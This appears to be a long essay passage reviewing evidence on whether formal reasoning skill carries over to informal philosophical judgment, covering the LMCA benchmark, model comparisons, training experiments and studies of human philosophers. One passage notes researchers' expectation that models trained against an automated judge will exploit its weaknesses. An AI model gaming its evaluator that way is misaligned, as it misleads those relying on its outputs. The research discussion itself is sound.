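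Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right ways of reasoning may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions, but thinks that Shulman's proposal brings us about as close to the right answers as we can get. In the comments at Forethought, one reader asked why we couldn't do better, since if we know of relevant differences between the two domains, we can try to adjust for them by thinking carefully. Someone replied that we could also test the AIs on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. The reader thought this was better, but said that there is more to epistemology than extrapolating from labelled examples, because we can also ask whether the rules an AI follows are plausible in themselves.

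The reader also asked how we should decide which philosophical answers to label as right, which is a serious difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers plausibly know that average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize average well-being, is false. If a test's answer key marked the view as false, an AI that gave a good new defence of it would lose marks, and the test would measure agreement with whoever wrote the key.

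Another of Bentham's Bulldog's plans is meant to avoid this problem. Philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reached, and the best AIs of each generation would then grade the next. The plan depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Another commenter doubted that they can, and the same isn't true of every skill. For instance, checking that a chess move is the best one can be as hard as finding it.

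### What formal philosophy adds

Many questions in formal philosophy have answers that a proof or a calculation can check, and they concern topics that informal philosophers also discuss, such as rational choice, free will and the existence of God. It is therefore a smaller step to infer skill at informal philosophy from skill at formal philosophy than from skill at physics or coding. For example, someone who can work out what causal and evidential decision theory recommend in new cases at least understands the views she has to choose between. Even an excellent programmer who gets these cases wrong is in no position to reject either theory.

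Inferring good philosophical judgment from checkable skill is still a step, because the checkable part of formal philosophy leaves out the choice of model. Reasoner R could favour evidential decision theory and reasoner S causal decision theory, and both could answer every capability question on DTBench correctly. Kimi's training, for example, changed its opinion of the theories but hardly affected its score on those questions.

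We also can't settle which decision theory is right by asking which gets better results. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem disagree about which comparison of their winnings measures success, and playing more games wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Formal philosophy offers an unusual opportunity to test informal judgment. People often form an opinion of an argument before anyone has formalized it, and a theorem prover can later show whether they were right about what follows from what. For instance, readers of Gödel's ontological argument missed a contradiction that a prover later found. Researchers could show a model new philosophical axioms and ask, before it attempts a proof, how likely the axioms are to be consistent. If its estimates were usually good, that would show it can reliably judge whether such axioms are consistent, but not that it can judge whether to believe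 them.

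## Evidence from language models on informal argument

Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to informal questions is partly empirical. Testing it requires measuring how well a model judges arguments that no proof can settle. Cooper, Oesterheld and their colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) for this purpose. It enlarges their 2025 dataset of rated arguments and tests whether a language model can tell good objections from bad ones.

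### Rating objections without an answer key

Each item in LMCA consists of a *position*, a text that argues for some view, and a *critique*, an argument against it. The topics include decision theory, ethics and the risks of advanced AI. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had collected 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. The experts score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, of which these matter most:

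- *Centrality*: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- *Correctness*: what proportion of the critique's own statements are true.

They also rate its clarity, its "dead weight" (padding that contributes nothing), whether it sticks to a single issue, and its overall quality.

In the rubric's numerical example, the position is that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z is 75 per cent likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3, because without X the probability of Z would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. If the critique is half convincing, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 1/6, the share of the position that the critique refutes. To reach the overall rating,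 the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for things such as insight and errors.

The ratings depend on what the position claims. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being, and Bob objects that the theory can't handle infinite amounts of well-being. This is a sensible objection, but if Alice has said that she is discussing only finite cases, it is nearly irrelevant, even if it is true. A rater can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is right.

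Epoch AI describes a model's score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If a model rates every critique 0.2 too high, this does not lower its score, because a constant difference does not affect the correlation. Human ratings contain some random error, so even an ideal judge would not score 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that such a judge would score about 85.

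### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that one cannot derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. One position in the dataset purports to do exactly that:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and on this position both premises are purely factual. The first is about what someone believes, and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

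One critique is that the argument is valid but its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise uses the word only to report what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can still accept it.

Another critique is that the second premise contains an "ought". For the argument to work, this premise must imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Even if the second premise alone doesn't oblige anybody to do anything, it supplies a rule for getting from facts about her beliefs to obligations, and defenders of the gap between "is" and "ought" deny that facts alone can supply such a rule.

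Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9 overall. It correctly noted that the argument is valid and that the first premise describes a belief. But it then claimed that the content of the belief puts a hidden "ought" in the premise, and concluded that the critique refutes the position. This was one of its largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider this kind of failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning, fairly typical. Including worked examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

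Opus 4 got the logic right but misidentified which premise has moral content. A proof assistant could not have corrected this error, because the two critiques differ over that premise and the conclusion follows in both.

### How far to trust the ratings

A high score on LMCA mainly shows agreement with one person, Emery Cooper. She rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so at most 695 of the 2,140 ratings come from anyone else.

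To find out how much her ratings reflect personal taste, the researchers had four to six people independently rate about 50 critiques. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, and were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Afterwards, nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views about its conclusion, as expected if experts can judge arguments without first settling the question. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less.

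Some disagreements remained, including one over a critique of the position that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom because only active interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed at birth. Both live with the same limitation, so according to the critique it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four experts rated the strength of this critique at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. The comparison relies on an intuition, so it can't persuade a reader who doesn't share it.

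A model could also exploit the difference in style between the experts' critiques and the weaker model-written ones. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post on training models with LMCA, reports how the open model Qwen 3.6-27B rated critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It gave ratings of at least 0.9 to 29 per cent of those written by models, but to only 10 per cent of those written by people. So this model was not exploiting the difference in style, and fluent prose may even have misled it, though the model-written critiques were also somewhat harder because researchers had chosen some of them for fooling other models. Its ratings hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it was probably not relying on the exact wording either, but it could have used other superficial cues that survive rewording.

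### Models with and without extended thinking

If training on mathematics and code improved reasoning in general, one might expect reasoning models to judge critiques better when they think at length first. In a 2025 paper posted in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without extended thinking, the long reasoning that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

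A model's error measured how often it ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with worse mistakes counting more. If the expert rated two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, ranking them the wrong way round added 0.7 to the error before averaging. For critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43, it added only 0.02. Random ratings gave an average error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080. Half of the ten pairs are shown below.

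| Model | Error without extended thinking | Error with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Extended thinking reduced the error in six of the ten pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. No change was larger than 0.015, while the margin of error on each figure was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues found this surprising because they believe longer reasoning can help. Their best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that what models learn there does not generalize to conceptual questions.

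That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Switching off extended thinking does not undo a model's training. If learning mathematics had made Claude Opus 4.1 a better judge of arguments, it would presumably have judged them better with extended thinking on or off, so the comparison would not have revealed the improvement. Models without extended thinking could also write out some reasoning in their answers, as Opus 4 did about Aunt Dahlia, so the comparison was only between more and less reasoning.

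A smaller test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compared ratings given after written reasoning with immediate ratings. With written reasoning, the error of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of Qwen 3.6-27B fell from 0.108 to 0.100. Writing out reasoning therefore seems to help at least the stronger model. The test did not examine whether practice on mathematics contributed to the improvement.

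### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The best models have improved steadily since then. In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a weighted average of three benchmarks. LMCA counts for 60 per cent, while ACCoRD, the test of consistency, and the capability questions of DTBench, the test of decision theory, count for 20 per cent each. The estimated ceiling is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

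The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, reached 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Extrapolating from this trend, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

Two of the index's six authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the other four work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The index appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and an Anthropic model ranked first. Epoch AI also publishes the LMCA scores, but it takes them from the index's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check. LMCA is not public, which makes it less likely that models were trained on it, but outside researchers can ask Redwood for access.

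The index currently tests only how well models judge arguments, so a high score does not show that a model can think of good objections itself. Researchers can also use LMCA to test writing, by having one model write a new critique of a position and another rate it after seeing the existing critiques and their ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that these automatic ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index.

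### Formal and informal scores of the same models

Despite its 98 per cent on DTBench's capability questions, Claude Fable 5 had a lower score on the index than Opus 5. Its near-perfect result on DTBench contributes a little over 19 points to its total, so it must have earned less than about 54 points from LMCA and ACCoRD. The estimated ceiling for those two together is 71. A model can therefore be almost perfect at working out what decision theories recommend and still be well short of the ceiling on less checkable tasks. (When Fable 5 refused to answer a question, Opus 5 answered it instead, so the figures don't describe Fable 5 alone.)

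Several models from the 2025 paper also took ProofGrid and ZebraLogic, the logic tests described earlier in the sections on proofs. The last column below gives the average difference between a model's ratings and the human ratings across all seven dimensions.

| Model | Logic test | Score (per cent) | Error in rating critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProofGrid, a harder proof-writing task | 22 | 0.236 |
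| o4-mini | the same | 6 | 0.276 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ProofGrid, a simpler proof-writing task | 94 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4.1 | the same | 35 | 0.338 |
| o1 | ZebraLogic grid puzzles | 81.0 | 0.321 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | the same | 36.2 | 0.290 |

In the first pair, the better prover was clearly the better judge. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were too close to separate as judges, despite a 59-point gap in writing proofs. In the third, Claude judged critiques better than o1, although it solved fewer than half as many puzzles. This last result depends on the version of Claude, since the June 2024 version had a larger error (0.357) than o1. The comparisons show that a large advantage in logic need not bring a comparable advantage in judging arguments, though three pairs are too few to establish a general pattern.

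### Why a correlation might reflect general capability

Across a wide range of models, formal and informal scores would probably still rise together. In the 2025 paper, newer models mostly judged critiques better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. The same is true of most benchmarks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses a model's position on that scale to estimate its score on each benchmark.

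Suppose that general capability has a correlation of 0.9 with both logic scores and scores in judging arguments, and that nothing else connects the two skills. The correlation between the two scores would then be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though teaching a model more logic would not improve its judgment. To test whether logic improves judgment, researchers would have to compare models of equal general capability, and among those the correlation would be zero.

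The timing of the improvement doesn't help decide between the two explanations either. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen since late 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, which fits with training on checkable tasks carrying over to conceptual reasoning. But Epoch AI finds that the best score for general capability has also risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Developers changed much else in that period, including their training data.

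Psychologists address this problem by checking whether a test agrees more closely with other tests of the same skill (convergent validity) than with tests of different skills (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. A benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, classifies school mathematics, legal support for claims and common-sense inference all as "reasoning", for example. If LMCA scores agreed as closely with mathematics scores as with other ratings of informal argument, it would be hard to maintain that LMCA measures a separate skill.

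Some evidence suggests that the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures more than general capability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were each their company's best model on many other benchmarks in August 2026, but not on the index.

### Training experiments

A better test is to train a model on checkable tasks and compare its performance before and after. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) comes close to this. It examined more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics and measured how far their gains extended to other reasoning tasks, such as planning, and to tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some models' gains carried over and others' did not, so success in mathematics does not guarantee improvement elsewhere. Following instructions is also very different from judging a philosophical argument.

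*ArgGYM* (2026) uses training material closer to philosophy. Its problems concern *defeasible* reasoning, in which new information can overturn a good conclusion. If you promised to meet someone for lunch, you should normally go, but not if your child has just had an accident. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. A program generates the problems and checks the answers, so training a model on them requires no human marking.

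The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and it improved on eleven of ArgGYM's twelve tasks, but its overall results on two other logic benchmarks did not change. On 440 yes-or-no questions about defeasible reasoning from one of those benchmarks, its accuracy fell by 2 points, or about nine questions. The largest declines, of more than 6 points, were on one type of reasoning about exceptions and on reasoning about which of several considerations has priority. Its training had included very similar problems in a different format, but this did not improve its accuracy on these questions. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed by no more than 0.6 points.

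The training also failed on one task within ArgGYM itself, constructing a preference between premises. Only 1 of 2,480 attempts during training earned a reward, so the training had almost no successes to reinforce. This limit may matter for philosophy if some kinds of good argument are equally rare in a model's attempts.

Neither study tested anything like LMCA. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) observes that most work on training models with verifiable rewards also evaluates them on tasks with verifiable answers. Training on mathematics instead of open-ended questions usually changes both what a model practises on and how its answers are rewarded. *Where and What to Reward?* therefore varies the two separately, keeps the rest of the training the same, and measures transfer in both directions. Including LMCA among the tests in an experiment like this would address the question much more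 directly than comparing finished models can.

Training models directly to judge arguments works well. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on expert ratings of critiques and tested it on critiques it had not seen. The training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus. In one longer run, training on only 262 rated critiques cut the model's error by about half, from 0.111 to 0.053. The researchers conclude that models have abilities in conceptual reasoning that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

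The model may also have improved by learning one expert's standards. Nearly all the ratings used for training and testing come from Cooper, so the model could have learned, for example, how much detail she requires before she counts a position as refuted. The gains survived rewording, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because rewording doesn't change who did the rating. Testing the trained model against philosophers from outside the team would help show whether its judgment improved or it only got better at imitating Cooper. The researchers next plan to use such judges to train models to write arguments, and they expect that those models will often learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

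## Evidence from human philosophers

Researchers can also study people to learn whether formal skill improves informal judgment. Some philosophers write proofs professionally and others never do, and psychologists have tested the effects of logic courses for decades.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that training in logic improves reasoning, that people who are good at formal reasoning or unusually reflective tend to hold particular philosophical views, and that formally skilled people judge informal questions better than other people do. The first two could be true even if the third is false. A logic course might teach students to reason correctly with "if" without changing their opinions about free will, and logicians might mostly agree about free will and be wrong. To test the third claim, researchers need a standard of good judgment that doesn't just reward agreement with their own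 opinions.

### Courses in logic and statistics

Psychologists often test reasoning about conditionals with a card puzzle that Peter Wason devised. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it.

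In 1986 Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver reported that students reasoned no better about conditionals after a semester-long course in logic. Cheng and Holyoak (1985) had already offered an explanation in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, proposing that people rarely apply abstract rules to realistic situations and instead use rules for familiar kinds of situation, such as needing permission to do something. Suppose beer drinkers must be over 18, and the cards describe a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 30-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see at once that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to the E and the 7. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, teaching people such practical rules improved their reasoning both immediately and a week or two later, while teaching formal rules did not help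 even immediately.

Critics have since questioned whether the test used in 1986 measured reasoning well. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, therefore gave a more sophisticated test to students taking a course in formal logic. Students who had studied logic before improved significantly, but beginners did not. One course may be too little to improve reasoning, though the students who choose to take more logic may also be the ones who learn most from it.

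Studying mathematics may change how people reason with "if", though perhaps not towards the reading that logic courses teach. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed students who had chosen either mathematics or English literature after compulsory schooling. Without being taught conditional logic, the mathematics students moved towards what psychologists call the "defective" conditional, on which "if p then q" is irrelevant when p is false. (A bet that the match will be a draw if it rains works this way when the bookmaker returns the stake on a dry day.) Attridge and Inglis treat the material conditional, which is true whenever p is false, as correct. But philosophers disagree about whether it captures the English "if", so the students' reading may be no worse.

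Training in statistics has had clearer benefits. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that large samples are a more reliable guide than small ones. After brief sessions, people used statistical reasoning more often and more skillfully. Someone might learn not to judge a restaurant by one bad meal. Fong and colleagues think such teaching can work because people already have a rough, intuitive grasp of the law.

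*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, examined how graduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry affected reasoning about statistics, about conditionals and about whether a study had separated the possible causes of a result. Training in psychology and medicine had large effects. Abstract teaching can therefore carry over to everyday problems, though how well seems to depend on the subject. But the test problems had right answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about questions on which experts disagree.

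### Studying philosophy

Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 American undergraduates at 804 colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Philosophy majors do well on the GRE and the LSAT, the entrance tests for graduate and law schools, but they might have done well whatever they studied. Students who scored one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely scores spread) higher on the verbal part of the SAT, which they take before college, had 57 per cent higher odds of choosing philosophy.

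To allow for this, Prinzing and Vazquez estimated how philosophy majors would compare with other students with the same SAT scores. They also used two questionnaires on intellectual habits, adjusting for the answers students gave in their first year.

| Measure in the final year | Philosophy majors' advantage, in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
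| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE, quantitative | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind (curiosity, rigour) | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation (open-mindedness) | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The adjusted averages were 573 versus 540 points on the verbal GRE (maximum 800) and 157 versus 155 on the LSAT (maximum 180).

A randomized experiment would be more convincing, but few students would agree to have their major assigned at random. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning. Some students may therefore have chosen philosophy because they were better at logic than their SAT scores suggested. The students also reported their own test scores.

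The results also don't show which part of a philosophy degree helps. The comparison groups all philosophy majors together, regardless of how many logic courses they took, so the gains could come entirely from reading difficult texts and writing essays. Philosophy majors had no advantage in mathematics, which suggests that they got better at what they practised rather than at every kind of reasoning.

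Of the five measures, the LSAT comes closest to informal judgment, because many of its questions are about short everyday arguments. A question might ask which unstated assumption an argument needs. But each question has one correct answer, and it is easier to mark whether someone has found a missing assumption than how well they have decided whether to believe it. Prinzing and Vazquez mention a 2024 study by Farieta and Delprato that used a more relevant test. Its results suggest that studying philosophy made trainee schoolteachers in Colombia better at reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text.

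### Reflection and philosophical views

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people check an answer that comes quickly to mind. In one question, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people must work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people's first answer is 100 minutes.

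Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with philosophical training do much better on this test than others, and Nick Byrd's later work supports this. Some of the difference probably exists before the training. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the population average.

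Byrd also compared reflection scores with philosophical views, in samples that included philosophers. People who did better on reflection tests were more likely to prefer atheism to theism and to accept harming one person to save several. Most of the correlations between reflection and philosophical views disappeared when he controlled for other differences between people, such as numeracy, education and personality.

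Even a correlation that survived such checks would not show that reflective people have better judgment. An atheist might take the correlation as evidence that reflection leads people to the truth, while a theist might reply that people who do well on trick questions have learned to distrust their first impressions, including some that are right. Both sides accept the test scores, so the scores can't settle the disagreement.

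### How specialists answer the two puzzles

The same difficulty affects what we can learn from specialists in formal philosophy. The best information about their views comes from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 1,785 (23 per cent) of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed the survey.

On Newcomb's problem, 39.0 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one. These percentages leave out the 714 respondents who, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. On Sleeping Beauty, 27.7 per cent favoured 1/3 and 18.6 per cent favoured 1/2. More than half gave neither answer, usually because they were undecided. The Sleeping Beauty question was optional for most respondents, so those particularly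 interested in it may have been more likely to answer.

Respondents could name decision theory, logic or epistemology as a specialty, but the survey had no separate category for formal epistemology. The table gives the results in per cent for philosophers at about 100 leading departments, with the number who answered each question in brackets.

| Specialty | One box | Two boxes | Beauty: 1/3 | Beauty: 1/2 |
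|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers (470; 191) | 28 | 43 | 27 | 20 |
| Epistemology (129; 70) | 32 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
| Logic (58; 28) | 26 | 43 | 36 | 14 |
| Decision theory (22; 13) | 23 | 73 | 54 | 8 |

Forty-eight decision theorists across all departments answered the question about Newcomb's problem. Of these, 73 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one.

Logicians answered Newcomb's problem almost exactly as other philosophers did. If general formal skill led people to take both boxes, logicians should have favoured two-boxing more than other philosophers did. Decision theorists' preference for two-boxing therefore probably has more to do with decision theory itself than with general formal skill. Studying the arguments may convince people that two-boxing is right, or the subject may attract people who already think so.

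An earlier PhilPapers survey, from 2009, fits either explanation. Among philosophy undergraduates, 40 favoured one box and 35 favoured two, while most took neither side. Among academic staff, 198 favoured one box and 292 favoured two. Bourget and Chalmers found that the views of people who took both surveys had mostly changed little, so if studying decision theory converts people, it probably does so early in their careers.

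The decision theorists' preference for 1/3 on Sleeping Beauty is based on only 13 answers, of which seven favoured 1/3 and one favoured 1/2.

### Why specialists' disagreement matters

In the survey, 73 per cent of decision theorists favoured two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, against 39 per cent of philosophers in general, and 21 per cent favoured one-boxing, against 31 per cent. The decision theorists' skill seems to improve their judgment if two-boxing is right and to worsen it if one-boxing is right, so nobody can tell from the survey which effect it has without first solving Newcomb's problem.

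One might reply that the specialists' opinion is our best evidence about the solution. Of the 45 decision theorists who took a side, 35 favoured two boxes and 10 favoured one. Suppose each of them judged independently and had a 60 per cent chance of being right. By Bayes' theorem, their votes should multiply the odds in favour of two-boxing by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(35 − 10) = 1.5^25, or about 25,000.

Hardly anyone thinks a vote could settle the matter so decisively. Decision theorists read the same papers and learn from one another, so their opinions are far from independent. Giving each specialist a 60 per cent chance of being right also assumes that skill in decision theory makes someone likely to be right about Newcomb's problem, which is what we wanted to find out. If the chance were only 40 per cent, the same votes would support one-boxing just as strongly.

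Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that their survey is a guide to the truth. It might be one if philosophers' views tended to converge on the truth, but they think it is unclear whether this happens.

The survey does support the more modest conclusion that formal skill, even at a professional level, doesn't guarantee the right verdict. If Newcomb's problem has a right answer, at least a fifth of the decision theorists who responded got it wrong, though presumably nearly all of them can work out what causal and evidential decision theory recommend.

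The Sleeping Beauty debate shows the same thing on a smaller scale. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) replies to Schwarz (2025), who defends Lewis's position in a new way. Ackermans improves the defence, then argues that it still fails. Greater skill at calculation would not obviously lead the two to agree.

Disagreement does not prove that either side is unreasonable. In the survey, 70.2 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, while 19.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite view. If the majority is right, someone can judge well and still reach a false conclusion. Researchers would then learn more by assessing how philosophers argue than by counting their verdicts.

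### Order effects in moral judgments

Researchers can also look for judgments that change when they shouldn't. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In the 2020 survey, 63 per cent of philosophers favoured diverting the trolley and 22 per cent favoured pushing the man. The order in which someone reads the two cases shouldn't change their judgment of either, because it can't change the right answers.

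In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which moral cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments as well as other people's. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. In a second study, published in 2015, order and wording affected philosophers at least as much as other academics. Making people pause to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effects, which were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue.

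Some philosophers defend their expertise by saying it lies in building and criticizing arguments, not in first reactions to a case. Others expect trained philosophers to have more reliable reactions too, at least in their own fields. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested the second view by checking expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, although in some cases they did slightly better than laypeople.

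These experiments are evidence that philosophical training gives little protection against some irrelevant influences. They are weaker evidence about formal skill, because they compared philosophers with other people rather than logicians with philosophers who never use logic. A decision theorist and an ethicist with no formal training both count as experts in such a study.

### A study that would test both skills

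None of the studies described above measured formal skill and the quality of informal argument in the same philosophers. A study that did so would need a separate test of each.

The formal test could include proofs, probability problems with unfamiliar stories, and questions about what a newly invented decision theory recommends. In the informal test, philosophers would rate critiques of short texts and write critiques of their own. Judges from rival camps would assess the answers without knowing who wrote them. The experts who rated critiques for LMCA resolved most of their large disagreements through discussion, so this kind of judging seems feasible.

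As with language models, the researchers would have to control for general ability, for instance by comparing people with equal scores on a verbal ability test.

Testing only professional philosophers could also give a misleading result. Suppose 400 people apply for jobs in philosophy. A hundred are good at both formal work and informal argument, a hundred only at formal work, a hundred only at informal argument, and a hundred at neither, so the two skills are unrelated. If departments hire everyone who has at least one of the skills, half of the 200 formally skilled hires will be good at informal argument, compared with all of the other 100. Formal skill would then seem to go with worse judgment, but only because of how the departments chose people.

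The study should therefore include students, and preferably follow them over time. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to an extra course in, say, logic or history, and test their informal arguments before and after. This is easier than randomly assigning students to a whole degree. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, researchers would need about 194 people, four times the number of decision theorists in the survey.

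### From people to language models

Even if skill in logic and philosophical judgment are strongly correlated in people, they might not be in language models. A person brings the same memory, patience and attention to proofs as to informal arguments. People also usually learn advanced logic in departments where they have to write essays and answer objections, so someone who can construct a difficult proof has probably practised informal argument too. But developers can train a model on huge numbers of automatically marked proofs without giving it comparable practice in judging philosophical arguments. A high score in logic is therefore a less reliable sign of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

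People's failures to transfer what they learn may not recur in models. The beginners who gained nothing from one logic course had done only a semester's exercises, and a model can practise on far more. Models also learn first from a vast amount of human writing, where formal and informal arguments often appear side by side, which might help them apply what they learn from one to the other.

Training experiments on models have one advantage over studies of people. Researchers can train two identical copies of a model differently, so they don't have to worry, as Prinzing and Vazquez did, that better reasoners had chosen to take the course.
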